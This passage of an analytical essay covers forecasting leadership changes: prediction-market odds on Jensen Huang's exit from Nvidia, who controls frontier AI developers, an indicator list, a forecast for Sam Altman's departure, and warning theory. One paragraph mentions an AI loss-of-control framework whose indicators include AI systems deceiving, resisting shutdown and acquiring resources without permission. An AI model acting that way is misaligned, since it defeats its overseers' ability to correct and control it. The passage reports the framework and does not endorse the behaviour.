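By 9 November, trades in each of the main contracts on Huang's exit totalled only about $240,000 to $305,000. International Business Times warns that a few large bets can move the odds in markets this small. Prices for an exit by the end of the year were still close on the two platforms, at 16% to 18%.

Prices for later dates differed between reports. For a departure before 2028, news reports from the days before his exit give Kalshi prices of 30%, 43% and 52%. The lowest comes from NDTV's *Will Jensen Huang Stay?*. News in those few days is unlikely to have changed his prospects for the following year so much, so thin trading probably explains most of the difference. An analyst should record prices over several days rather than rely on a single reading.

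Prices for distant events are also less accurate because traders have to tie up their money. If a safe investment earns 4% a year, a dollar due in two years is worth about 92 cents today. Even a trader who is certain that a chief executive will stay for two years therefore has no reason to pay more than 92 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if he does. The contract on his departure can then trade at 8 cents even if the chance that he leaves is close to zero. The error is smaller on platforms that pay interest on traders' stakes.

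Prices on rival outcomes may not add up to 100%. Just before Huang's return, Kalshi traders put the chance of an outside hire at 57%, an internal hire at 33% and Huang at about 16%, a total of 106%. An analyst can divide each figure by 1.06 so that they total 100%, which lowers Huang's chance to about 15%.

The wording of contracts can cause other kinds of mistakes. Kalshi uses Bloomberg News reports to settle its contracts on Huang's departure, while Polymarket relies on official statements from Huang and Nvidia, according to VietNamNet's *CEO Jensen Huang nguy cơ rời Nvidia lần nữa?*. A reliable leak reported by Bloomberg could therefore settle Kalshi's contract before Polymarket's. Polymarket's exit contract covered both resignation and removal, so traders did not have to decide whether Huang had been forced out. Jones said that Huang had "voluntarily resigned", but The Straits Times'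 *Nvidia chairman says board does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* describes Huang as apparently ousted by the board.

Neither platform's exit contract required him to stay away, though his absence of eleven days would pass the seven-day test that Altman's dismissal failed.

The 11% on the eve of his return was the chance that Huang would be Nvidia's next permanent chief executive, whenever the board chose one. Traders were even further off on the timing. Early on 23 November, separate Polymarket contracts cost 3 cents for a return by the end of the month and 10 cents for one by the end of the year, according to The Daily Beast's *‘Suspicious’ Polymarket Accounts Cash In on Sex-Mad CEO’s Return*.

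### What the denials of 17 November were worth

Hours after Huang publicly offered to come back, Jones told investors that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO", and Kress told CNBC that the board had decided not to. Five days later, the directors voted to take him back.

The denials were probably sincere. A chair who knowingly misleads investors on an earnings call risks a lawsuit, so Jones had more to lose than someone briefing a reporter anonymously. But he was describing what the directors intended that day, and they could change their minds. Kress's version sounded more final, although the decision was up to the directors, not her.

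A board that will never take its former leader back denies the rumour to end speculation, but a board that might take him back also has reason to deny it, because admitting doubt would weaken its position and unsettle possible successors. Suppose 90% of boards that never take the leader back would issue a firm denial, as would 70% of those that later do. The likelihood ratio for a return is then 0.70 / 0.90, or 0.78, so a denial lowers a 17% chance only to about 14%. These percentages are invented, and real ones can't be estimated from one case. A firm denial should be stronger evidence against a reversal the next day, because a board needs time to change course.

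The board's declaration of confidence on 8 November was no better a guide. It adds almost no information once the analyst has allowed for the inquiry announced in the same statement.

Staff and Microsoft had changed the directors' minds at OpenAI, so she could have learned more by asking who might do the same at Nvidia. By 16 November an open letter demanding Huang's return had more than 175,000 names, and the Financial Times had reported that his allies were organising to lobby the board and seeking White House support. President Donald Trump said that day that he "would certainly not mind" if Huang returned. Nolan (2026) reports in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* that Nvidia's shares also fell sharply that week.

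Some of the most important pressure was private. NOWnews' *黃仁勳恐二度下台？* reports Huang's later testimony that Vice President JD Vance called him to say that the government supported his return and could assure the board that he posed no security risk. Nvidia confirms that senior officials gave the board such input, but says the directors also met Huang and satisfied themselves about his candour. Trump claims that he convinced the directors. Outsiders could see that the government had influence, but not that it was using it in this way. Trump's public remarks were an unreliable guide, as he had proposed Tim Cook of Apple as the successor on the day of the resignation.

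### Whether informed traders give the secret away

If people who know a board's decision bet on it, the price may move before the announcement. Sixteen Polymarket accounts made more than $340,000 on Huang's return, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Daily Beast summarises. Their owners had funded all of them within the previous week, eleven only hours before the announcement. One began buying shortly after 2 a.m. on 23 November, when the directors had already voted, and paid 3 cents for the contract on a return by the end of the month. If the buyer knew about the vote, the price did not yet reflect it, and an analyst watching the price at that hour would have learned nothing about the decision.

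The trades do not prove inside knowledge. Bubblemaps, the analytics firm that found the accounts, grouped them by similar trading patterns and had no evidence of payments between them. Trump had also publicly called for Huang's reinstatement on Sunday night, which gave anyone a reason to buy. The campaign group Public Citizen wants an investigation, but its co-president concedes that the winners may have been lucky, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Demands Probe of Suspiciously Timed Bets on Huang's Reinstatement*. To judge whether new accounts are a useful indicator, someone would also have to count the new ones that bet on other candidates and lost.

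Some well-timed bets rest on public clues. Mint's *Who is the mystery trader Kenobi?* describes how Edwin Dorsey, a former investigative journalist, made about $928,000 on Kalshi from Huang's return. He had studied photographs from a corporate meeting about the ousting and followed the treasury secretary's television interviews. Trades like his are more useful to an analyst than insiders' trades, because she can look for the same clues.

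In another case the price did move early. About 11 hours before the announcement of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, traders began buying contracts on the winner, María Corina Machado, at 8 cents, and the price climbed steeply. The Norwegian Nobel Institute looked into a possible leak, according to Cryptonews' *Norway Probes Potential Insider Trading Scandal Sparked by Suspicious Polymarket Bets*. The committee had reportedly decided on Monday, but the price didn't surge until around midnight before Friday's announcement, so even if somebody leaked the name, the price gave only a tactical warning.

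Much larger samples exist for company takeovers. *Informed Options Trading Prior to Takeover Announcements* (Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam, 2019) examines trading in options on the target companies' shares for 1,859 US takeovers announced between 1996 and 2012. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it can gain many times its cost if a bidder offers well above the market price.

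They found abnormally high option trading before about 25% of the announcements. The excess was greatest in calls that would expire soon and were worth exercising only if the share price rose, the kind someone expecting a bid would buy. They judged that speculation, rumours and other innocent causes probably explained no more than half of the excess.

If a test for abnormal trading also raises a false alarm in 5% of ordinary months, the finding implies a likelihood ratio of roughly 25% divided by 5%, or 5. If a company has a 0.5% chance of receiving a bid in a given month, an alarm raises that to about 2.5%. The absence of an alarm has a ratio of 0.75 / 0.95, or 0.79, so it is only slightly reassuring.

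Takeovers probably suit this method better than dismissals, because a bid nearly always raises the target's share price, while investors may welcome or fear a chief executive's removal. In Huang's case the direction was clear, since the shares fell more than 8% when it was reported that the board might dismiss him and rose by about a third when he returned. Private companies have no listed options, so analysts can use only prediction markets for them, where the stakes are much smaller.

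### The odds of a second exit

The board continued its investigation after Huang returned. California's attorney general had served Nvidia with a subpoena, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, had opened a civil investigation. On 3 December Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee. He accepted that smugglers had probably obtained Nvidia chips but said he had no evidence that the company linked to the woman in the affair had smuggled them to China.

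Kalshi traders raised the chance of Jensen Huang leaving as Nvidia's CEO before March 2027 from about 20% before the hearing to about a third after it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang May Face Exit Again As Odds Rise*. They put the chance of him leaving before July at 41% and before 2028 at 48%. NOWnews reported that Polymarket's price for an exit by the end of 2027 reached 52% on 4 December. Nvidia's shares fell more than 8% that day, mostly after the news site Semafor reported that the company would delay its quarterly filing.

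A 33% chance over the 87 days from 4 December to 1 March implies a hazard of about 0.0046 a day, roughly a third higher than on 9 November. The implied rate falls to about 0.001 a day from March to July, so traders again expected most of the risk to come early.

Some dates that might matter were public. NOWnews reported that Huang was due at a classified hearing of the House Intelligence Committee on 10 December, and that Democrats would take control of both houses of Congress on 3 January. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who was to become chair of the Banking Committee, wanted to refer Huang to the Justice Department. During the Senate hearing, Trump told the New York Times that his view of Huang could easily change. The next day he said he had seen nothing that should make Huang leave.

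## Building an indicator list for frontier AI developers

A majority of Nvidia's directors could remove Jensen Huang as chief executive, but at the companies that train the most capable AI models, a trust, a charity or the chief executive himself often holds the deciding votes. An analyst has to work out who holds those votes before choosing indicators. The table describes the situation in early December 2026.

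| Developer | Who can remove its leader | Who chooses those people | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Board of the operating company | The OpenAI Foundation, a charity | Private, preparing to list |
| Anthropic | Board with seven seats | A trust elects four directors, and the founders can elect three | Listed since November 2026 |
| Google | Board of its parent, Alphabet | Mainly Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold about half the votes | Listed |
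| Meta | Board | Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive | Listed |
| xAI | Board and management of its parent, SpaceX | Elon Musk, the chief executive | Listed since June 2026 as part of SpaceX |

Zuckerberg holds most of Meta's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Musk has long held most of the votes at SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. If either man's directors turned against him, he could replace them. An analyst can therefore put the chance of the board dismissing the leader at either company close to zero and spend her time on the leader's plans, his health and any court case about his votes.

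Page and Brin no longer run Alphabet, and neither has a majority of the votes alone. Shareholders could probably force out the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, only if both men stopped supporting him. Google DeepMind, which trains the company's models, is a unit of Alphabet, so Pichai can replace its head without a shareholder vote.

### OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

In October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The foundation appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. These powers rest partly on terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

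Bret Taylor chairs the corporation's board. In July 2026 the board added the chief executives of the digital bank Nubank and of BNY Mellon to prepare for a possible stock market listing, according to Asianet Newsable. On paper, both the board and the foundation could act against Altman. But nearly the same people sat on both boards when OpenAI reorganised, so an analyst should check how far they still overlap before treating the foundation as an independent power.

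Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, describes a more complicated arrangement with two special shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, holds a Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders jointly hold a Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

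The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders together own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, based on the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which include some options. That is roughly an eighth of the shares outstanding. Without the Class F share, other investors could easily outvote the founders.

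The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to act through the board. With all seven seats filled, a dismissal would take four votes, which is the number of directors the trust elects. But one of those four seats was vacant in early October, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The charter then in force also let the chief executive break a tied vote, so the three remaining trust-elected directors would have needed support from Amodei's sister Daniela or from Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. An analyst should therefore find out whether the trust has filled the seat before judging its capability.

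It is harder to establish who can overrule the trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end a key part of the arrangement. The LessWrong post reports finding no such power in the charter and presumes that it is in the trust agreement, which is not public. After reading the prospectus, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees sided with them (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If he is right, the trust can safely oppose the founders only with the staff's support. OpenAI's directors were in a similar position in 2023, although their staff had no formal vote.

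### Removal by the board

Four OpenAI directors dismissed Altman in 2023 with no publicly visible preparation. The board could probably do the same again, because OpenAI is still private and a board majority needs no outside approval. Outsiders should therefore expect no lead time.

Listed companies reveal a little more because US rules require them to report a director's resignation within four business days, including any disagreement about how the company operates that led to it. Anthropic came under these rules when it listed. But a director who resigns in protest has often recently lost the argument, so the filing may describe a failed attempt to remove someone.

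A public inquiry is a more useful sign, though it may give very little warning. Nvidia's board announced one on 8 November, and Huang was out four days later.

### The exit of a founder

Founders can leave without anyone's approval. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he lost his board seat. Outsiders had plenty of warning, since he had voted to dismiss Altman and then almost vanished from public view. But his exit did not change who controlled OpenAI, because he no longer had a vote. An analyst concerned with control should therefore ask which votes a founder would take with them.

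A founder's departure would be an unusually important indicator at Anthropic because it could give outsiders the deciding vote on the questions that divide the founders most. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F share, according to Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority of them agrees, the share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary Class A shareholders, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. When all seven founders vote on a yes-or-no question, one side must have at least four votes. If one founder left, the other six could split three against three, and the public shareholders would then decide.

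The Class F share disappears once most of the founders have gone. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then split into three groups of similar size, with each director serving three years. Shareholders would need several annual elections to replace the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from that point.

Share sales will be a poor indicator that founders plan to leave. Anthropic's founders can sell some of their shares after the company publishes its results for the first quarter of 2027, and people whose wealth is nearly all in one company have a reason to sell whether or not they mean to leave.

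### A trust or foundation that uses its powers, or loses them

In April 2026 Anthropic's trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. Anthropic announced the appointment afterwards, and the trust had no duty to say anything beforehand. An outsider could have known that a seat was open but not whom the trust would choose. A trust that wanted to change the company's leadership could also replace board members without advance notice.

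According to the LessWrong post, the trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the trust could change character within a year or two without a shareholder vote. The annual election is the one regular date to watch. One new trustee means little, but if several left in the same year, an analyst would want to know why.

Taking powers away from a foundation is slower. A critic quoted by Fortune said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 terms if its structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. Officials in two states would have to agree. The request would probably leave a record or reach the press, which might give weeks or months of warning.

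Part of the critic's condition may already have been met. A 5 October headline on Fortune's *Sam Altman* page refers to OpenAI's "delayed IPO". But companies can delay listings for many reasons, and this delay is evidence of a change in the foundation's powers only if investors objected to the structure.

### Legal restructuring

A new legal structure takes documents and approvals, so outsiders usually get more time than they do before a board vote. Anthropic's founder share is a good example:

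- On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus. That draft contained no founder share, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), which compares the seven versions. A later draft added it, but outsiders could not read any of them until October.
- On 18 August the plan reached the press. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, cited two people familiar with it.
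- In September the company was asking its shareholders to approve the special shares (The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*).
- On 26 October Anthropic published the prospectus, and on 19 November its shares began trading.

The August report gave 93 days' warning of the listing, and the prospectus gave 24. Anthropic needed its investors' approval, and a plan that many investors know about is hard to keep secret. Press reports and shareholder requests are therefore better places to look than the final filing.

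Changing voting rights after a listing is even more visible. On 21 October Meta gave 90 days' notice that it would give shareholders new non-voting Class C shares, effective 19 January. Within a week, union pension funds and other investors had sued. They argue that Zuckerberg could sell billions of dollars of shares while cementing his voting control (Rutz, 2026, *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*). Dina (2026), in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*, adds that he could use the proceeds to pay a wealth tax.

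Meta has agreed not to issue the shares before or during the trial, which starts on 19 April 2027, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*. The date is worth marking, although Zuckerberg is unlikely to lose control at the trial. The investors want to stop him from gaining a new way to sell shares while keeping his votes, and if they win, he will still have the votes he holds now.

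### A deal that empties the company

One company can hire another's leaders and license its technology without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the three founders of Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi, along with most of its staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models. Inflection continued with a new chief executive and a different business. Outsiders learned of the deal when the companies announced it.

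There was more warning of the change at Windsurf, which makes software for programmers, although the warning pointed to the wrong buyer. In April 2025 the press reported that OpenAI was in talks to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. The purchase fell through, and on 11 July Google announced that it was hiring Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers, and paying about $2.4 billion in a deal that included a licence. Three days later another start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of the company.

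Anyone relying on Windsurf's leaders to stay had about twelve weeks' notice that the company was for sale. A warning that control would change by the end of the summer would have been right, even if the analyst had wrongly expected OpenAI to be the buyer.

These deals need little public preparation. The buyer acquires no controlling block of shares, so the deal may avoid the review and waiting period that a merger would bring. The best signs are a company's need for money or a stalled sale. Inflection and Windsurf were smaller than today's frontier developers, and it would be much harder to hire away the staff of a company with thousands of employees in a weekend. Such deals matter more for smaller developers and for suppliers that depend on a few researchers.

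### Government pressure

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. By mid-February the press was reporting that officials might label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then gave it until 27 February to agree. When it did not, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, the Pentagon moved to apply the label, and Anthropic sued.

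The lead time was less than two weeks from the press reports and about three days from the ultimatum. Officials had reason to make the threat public because they wanted Anthropic to give in before they had to carry it out. But a government can also act in private, as with Vice President Vance's call to Huang in November, which became public only afterwards.

The dispute did not change who controlled Anthropic. Dario Amodei was still chief executive when he rang the opening bell at the Nasdaq on 19 November. The Pentagon could take away business and frighten customers, but it had no vote on the board. Officials had also mentioned the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private companies to supply what national defence requires. Invoking it might have given the government a say over Anthropic's products without replacing the company's leaders. That would still have mattered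 a great deal to a customer.

### The list

The table gives three indicators for each route, with an innocent explanation beside each one.

| Route | Indicator | Where to look | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board removal | Directors open an inquiry or hire their own lawyers | Company statements, business press | A routine response to a scandal |
| Board removal | A director resigns over a disagreement | Company filings, or the press for OpenAI | A dispute about policy that is already over |
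| Board removal | New members change the likely vote count | Board announcements | Preparation for a listing |
| Founder exit | A founder gives up an operating role | Staff announcements | Illness or a special project |
| Founder exit | A founder makes no public appearance for three months | Events, papers, social media | Leave or confidential work |
| Founder exit | A founder sets up another company | Company registers, press | A side investment |
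| Trust or foundation | The trust replaces a sitting director | Company filings | A conflict of interest |
| Trust or foundation | Two or more trustees leave within a year | Governance pages | Terms that happened to end together |
| Trust or foundation | OpenAI asks to change its 2025 terms | Attorneys general, press | A technical correction |
| Restructuring | Shareholders receive a request to approve new voting rights | Press, shareholder notices | Rights that leave control where it is |
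| Restructuring | The company amends its charter | Delaware's company register, filings | A new funding round |
| Restructuring | Investors sue over voting rights | Delaware court records | A weak case |
| Licensing and hiring | Talks about a sale stall or collapse | Business press | A dispute about price |
| Licensing and hiring | The company fails to raise money it has sought | Business press, filings | A poor market for everyone |
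| Licensing and hiring | One rival hires two leaders within a month | Staff announcements | Ordinary competition for talent |
| Government pressure | An official sets a public deadline | Official statements, press | Bargaining |
| Government pressure | An agency cancels contracts or bans a product | Procurement notices, court filings | A dispute about terms of use |
| Government pressure | Officials say who should run the company | Speeches, hearings | Political theatre |

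This list has not been validated, and some of its indicators may turn out to be useless. It comes from reasoning about each company's rules and from a handful of examples, and an analyst cannot validate an indicator with the same examples that suggested it.

Testing the list properly will be slow, because forced departures at so few companies are too rare to show how often each indicator precedes one. But an analyst can soon measure how often the indicators appear when no change of control follows. If she checks five companies every quarter, she will have 40 observations in two years. An indicator that was a false alarm in 15 of them is of little use as a warning.

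No indications and warning framework for the governance of AI companies seems to exist. The nearest published one, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, covers AI systems that escape their operators' control. It proposes seven indicators, including deception, resistance to being shut down and attempts to acquire resources without permission. Its warning levels run from 0, when nobody has observed any indicator, to 5, when control mechanisms have failed and correction does not work. None of the seven indicators concerns a company's directors, owners or leaders.

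The levels could mislead if applied to companies, because they rise as observed incidents become more frequent and more serious. That suits a danger that builds up visibly, as the institute expects loss of control to do, but a board can dismiss a leader overnight with no visible signs beforehand. On such a scale, an outside observer would probably have put OpenAI at or near the bottom on 16 November 2023, the day before its board dismissed Altman.

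### Whether senior departures are a warning

Commentators often treat the departure of senior executives as a sign that a chief executive is in trouble. Recent departures at OpenAI are a test of this indicator. In August 2026 its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, and a former chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announced within days of each other that they were leaving. Fidji Simo, who had led its product and business work, had already stepped back because of a chronic illness.

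Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told CNBC that the company was so much in the spotlight that "every departure gets scrutinized in a way that it doesn't otherwise", Mint reported. He added that he and Altman were constants. Brockman had a reason to reassure people, and in 2023 he chaired the board without knowing that it was about to dismiss Altman. His assurance is therefore weak evidence of what the directors intend, but his point about scrutiny is sound. If reporters cover every exit at one company and few at another, the first will seem more troubled even if executives leave both at the same rate.

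Altman has stayed so far. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI published an essay under his and Brockman's names on 30 November, and that Brockman was still president. On 1 December Altman appeared as chief executive at a conference held by Amazon's cloud business (Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026)). Anyone who took the August departures as a sign that he would be gone by the end of November was wrong.

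Arithmetic suggests that this indicator is weak, although one false alarm would not show that by itself. Suppose a company has ten senior executives and each has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that at least three leave is about 32%. Even if three or more exits came before every forced departure of a chief executive, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 / 0.32, or about 3. If they came before 40% of forced departures, the ratio would be about 1.2, which would barely change the estimated chance of a forced departure.

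Executives' reasons for leaving are more informative than the number who leave. Simo cited her health, Lightcap had moved to special projects earlier in the year, and OpenAI had already chosen Dresser's successor. A resignation in protest at Altman's conduct would deserve more weight, as would a director's departure after a dispute with him. But an analyst who tracks only departures could still miss a key person. Mira Murati, the executive who supplied much of the evidence against Altman in 2023, was still in her job when the board acted.

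### A forecast for the first half of 2027

The customer's analyst can now ask a dated question about a real company: "Will OpenAI announce between 1 January and 30 June 2027 that Sam Altman has left or will leave the post of chief executive, in a forced departure?"

She counts the departure as forced if OpenAI says the board removed him, or if at least two of Reuters, the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times report within 30 days that directors, owners or a government pressed him to leave. A move to another post, such as chair, counts as leaving. If he is back as chief executive within seven days, the answer is no.

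She starts from a forced-departure rate of 3.5% a year, with a range of 2% to 7%. These are the figures suggested earlier for AI developers, and Altman's length of service gives her no reason to change them. He has led OpenAI since 2019, and Jenter and Lewellen's rate for chief executives in their seventh and eighth years is 3.3%. With a constant hazard, a yearly rate of 3.5% again gives about 1.8% for the half-year. She then adjusts for three things:

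- Several executives left in 2026. She uses the ratio of 1.2 from the calculation above.
- OpenAI had serious safety problems. It disclosed in July that its models had been involved in what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident", and in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Failures like these can cost a chief executive his job, but the directors have had months to act and have not. She gives them a ratio of 1.5.
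- She assumes that a search in early December finds no credible report of a rift between Altman and the directors. If the press would learn of a rift before 30% of forced departures, and would report one in 2% of other half-years, the ratio for finding nothing is 0.70 / 0.98, or about 0.7.

The low and high columns show how much the answer depends on these choices. In the high column, she assumes that the press would learn of a rift before only 12% of forced departures, so the absence of press reports about one reassures her less.

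| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate of forced departure | 2% | 3.5% | 7% |
| Chance over 181 days | 1.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Ratio for executive departures | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Ratio for safety problems | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Ratio for no reported rift | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Final probability | 0.7% | 2.2% | 9.0% |

Her forecast is 2%. Only the starting rates are measured, and those come from listed companies rather than AI developers. The ratios are judgements, and multiplying them assumes that the safety problems did not cause the executives to leave. If they did, 2.2% is slightly too high.

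Even the high estimate is below the 12.5% at which a second supplier was worth its cost in the earlier example, so a customer with those costs should do nothing yet. A credible report of a rift would change the estimate most. It would replace the ratio of 0.7 with 0.30 / 0.02, or 15, and raise the probability to about 32%. On the analyst's assumptions, however, 70% of forced departures would come without such a report.

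## Issuing the warning and judging it afterwards

The analyst's April warning about the invented company had no probability or time window, unlike her forecast for OpenAI. She told the head of purchasing only that the board was "probably" preparing to remove the chief executive, so he had to guess how likely that was, how long the danger would last and how much to spend on it.

### What a usable warning contains

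A warning should give the event, its probability, the window, the evidence, what would change the estimate and what the recipient could do at each level of risk. In April she might have written:

> The chance that the company announces the forced departure of its chief executive between 1 May and 31 October is about 17%, but could be as low as 7% or as high as 27%. The riskiest periods are the two weeks around the May shareholder meeting and the October loan deadline, but the board could act on any day. A newspaper reports that two directors have hired a new law firm, the board has met without the chief executive, and the chair has stopped mentioning him. A quarrel about a factory could explain all three. The estimate will rise above 50% if an outsider agrees to serve as interim chief executive, and fall below 5% if the chief executive signs a new contract. For now, we recommend checking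 your contract and copying your data. We recommend looking for a second supplier if the estimate passes 20%.

She averages her two earlier results to get 17%, because she thinks the indications are as likely to be independent as to share a cause.

She gives a number because people read words differently. *Value of Precision* (2017) recounts how American military planners privately gave the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 about a 30% chance of success. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable.

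American agencies also label their judgements as high, moderate or low confidence, but Copple says people outside the agencies often do not understand the difference between moderate and high. Readers can mistake confidence for probability, but an analyst may be highly confident that an event has only a 2% chance of happening. A range such as 7% to 27% conveys the analyst's uncertainty with less risk of confusion.

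Vague wording about the event does similar damage. In November 1941 the US Navy warned that Japanese forces seemed ready for a "sudden aggressive move in any direction". Readers can easily assume that the danger lies elsewhere, and Navy analysts in Hawaii expected an attack on British Malaya. According to Copple, the two commanders in Hawaii waited for clearer information, and the Navy did not share its warning with the Army's intelligence staff there. An hour before the attack on Pearl Harbor, radar operators saw aircraft approaching, but the duty officer mistook the aircraft for American bombers and told the operators to ignore them.

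### When it pays to prepare

If preparing costs C and would avert a loss of L, preparing is worthwhile when the probability of the event is greater than C / L. Meteorologists have long used this rule. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a weather forecasting model, restates the rule and adds that preparing for an extreme event is often worthwhile even when its probability is small.

The table applies the rule to the customer, with invented costs.

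| Precaution | Cost | Loss it averts | Pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether the contract survives a change of control, and get spoken promises in writing | $1,000 | $50,000 | 2% |
| Copy the data out of the company's systems and test the copy | $5,000 | $100,000 | 5% |
| Find a second supplier | $50,000 | $400,000 | 12.5% |
| Keep a crisis team on call for 30 days | $90,000 | $400,000 | 22.5% |

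Each row assumes that the customer takes no other precaution. If he has already checked the contract and copied the data, he has averted $150,000 of the $400,000 loss. A second supplier can then avert only the remaining $250,000, so it is worth the cost only if the probability is above 20%, instead of 12.5%. At 17%, he should therefore take the two cheap precautions and hold off on the second supplier.

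A small firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $400,000 should prepare at a lower probability than the rule gives, because the rule is based only on average costs. The rule also depends on the analyst's probabilities being accurate. If only 6% of the events she puts at 17% happen, her customers will spend too much on preparation.

### The price in false alarms

Suppose the analyst watches ten companies for a year and each has a 0.9% chance of a forced departure in any month, or about 10% a year. Her method raises an alarm in 80% of the months with a departure and in 5% of the months without one. Over 120 company-months she can expect 1.08 departures, about 0.86 true alarms and 5.9 false ones, so roughly one alarm in eight is true.

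When the probability is one in eight, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than about an eighth of the loss it would prevent. Checking the contract and copying the data easily meet this test, the second supplier roughly breaks even, and the crisis team costs too much. At the same probability, an employee could reasonably postpone signing a new contract for a week, but probably should not resign. An embassy could update its list of citizens but should not evacuate them.

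At the more typical rate of 3% a year, only about one alarm in 25 would be true, and the customer could justify doing little more than checking the contract.

The analyst could wait for stronger evidence before raising an alarm. Suppose a stricter method catches only 50% of departures but gives a false alarm in 1% of quiet months. The table compares the two methods for a customer who depends on all ten companies and pays for the precaution at every alarm.

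| | Sensitive method | Strict method |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms in a year | 6.8 | 1.7 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 13% | 31% |
| Yearly gain from copying data at each alarm | $52,000 | $45,000 |
| Yearly gain from finding a second supplier at each alarm | $5,000 | $130,000 |

The sensitive method is better when the precaution is cheap and the strict method is better when it is expensive, so no single alarm level suits every customer. If the warning gives a probability, each customer can apply their own threshold. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) notes that forecasts in general are potentially most valuable to users whose ratio of precaution cost to avoidable loss equals the event's base rate, so the rarer the event, the cheaper the precaution must be relative to the loss for a forecast to reach that potential value.

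Researchers also compare the gain from a forecast with the gain from a perfect forecast, as *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) does for icy roads. By that measure, the sensitive method achieves 1% of the possible gain from second suppliers and the strict method 34%.

Setting targets for detection and false alarms instead can distort decisions about when to warn. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, give an example from their own employer, the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. For fire weather, the bureau aims to detect at least 70% of events each year while keeping false alarms to at most 40% of warnings. A forecaster who has detected plenty of events by late in the year but raised too many false alarms would best meet these targets by warning only when an event is nearly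 certain, so people in danger would get less warning in December than in January.

Such targets are also much harder to meet when events are rare. With departures at 0.9% a month, the analyst would have to raise false alarms in no more than about 0.4% of quiet months to meet the bureau's target. Taggart and colleagues recommend fixing the probability threshold in advance, based on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. For the second supplier, a miss costs an extra $350,000 and a false alarm costs $50,000, so their formula gives a threshold of 12.5%, the same as the rule above.

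### How a good source loses credibility

False alarms also make people less willing to believe the next warning. Grabo's clearest example is the German attack on the Netherlands in May 1940. Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy chief of German counterintelligence, told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin nearly every date Hitler set, beginning with 12 November 1939. He also reported the postponements, of which there were reportedly 29. He gave a week's notice of the final date, 10 May, and other evidence pointed the same way, but the Dutch did not even put their forces on alert.

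Their doubts were understandable, since a fraud could also have kept announcing attacks and then postponements. But if Hitler set about thirty dates and kept one, each new date still had roughly a 3% chance of being the real one. An alert was worthwhile if it did less than a thirtieth of the harm it would prevent if the attack came. It is uncertain how much harm it would have prevented, because the Belgians did go on alert and Germany still defeated them in less than three weeks.

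An enemy can also create this fatigue deliberately. In the year before June 1950, American agencies received about one warning a month about North Korea, and Grabo thinks North Korean or Soviet intelligence may have planted most or all of them. When another report named a date in June, the agencies gave it no more weight than the others.

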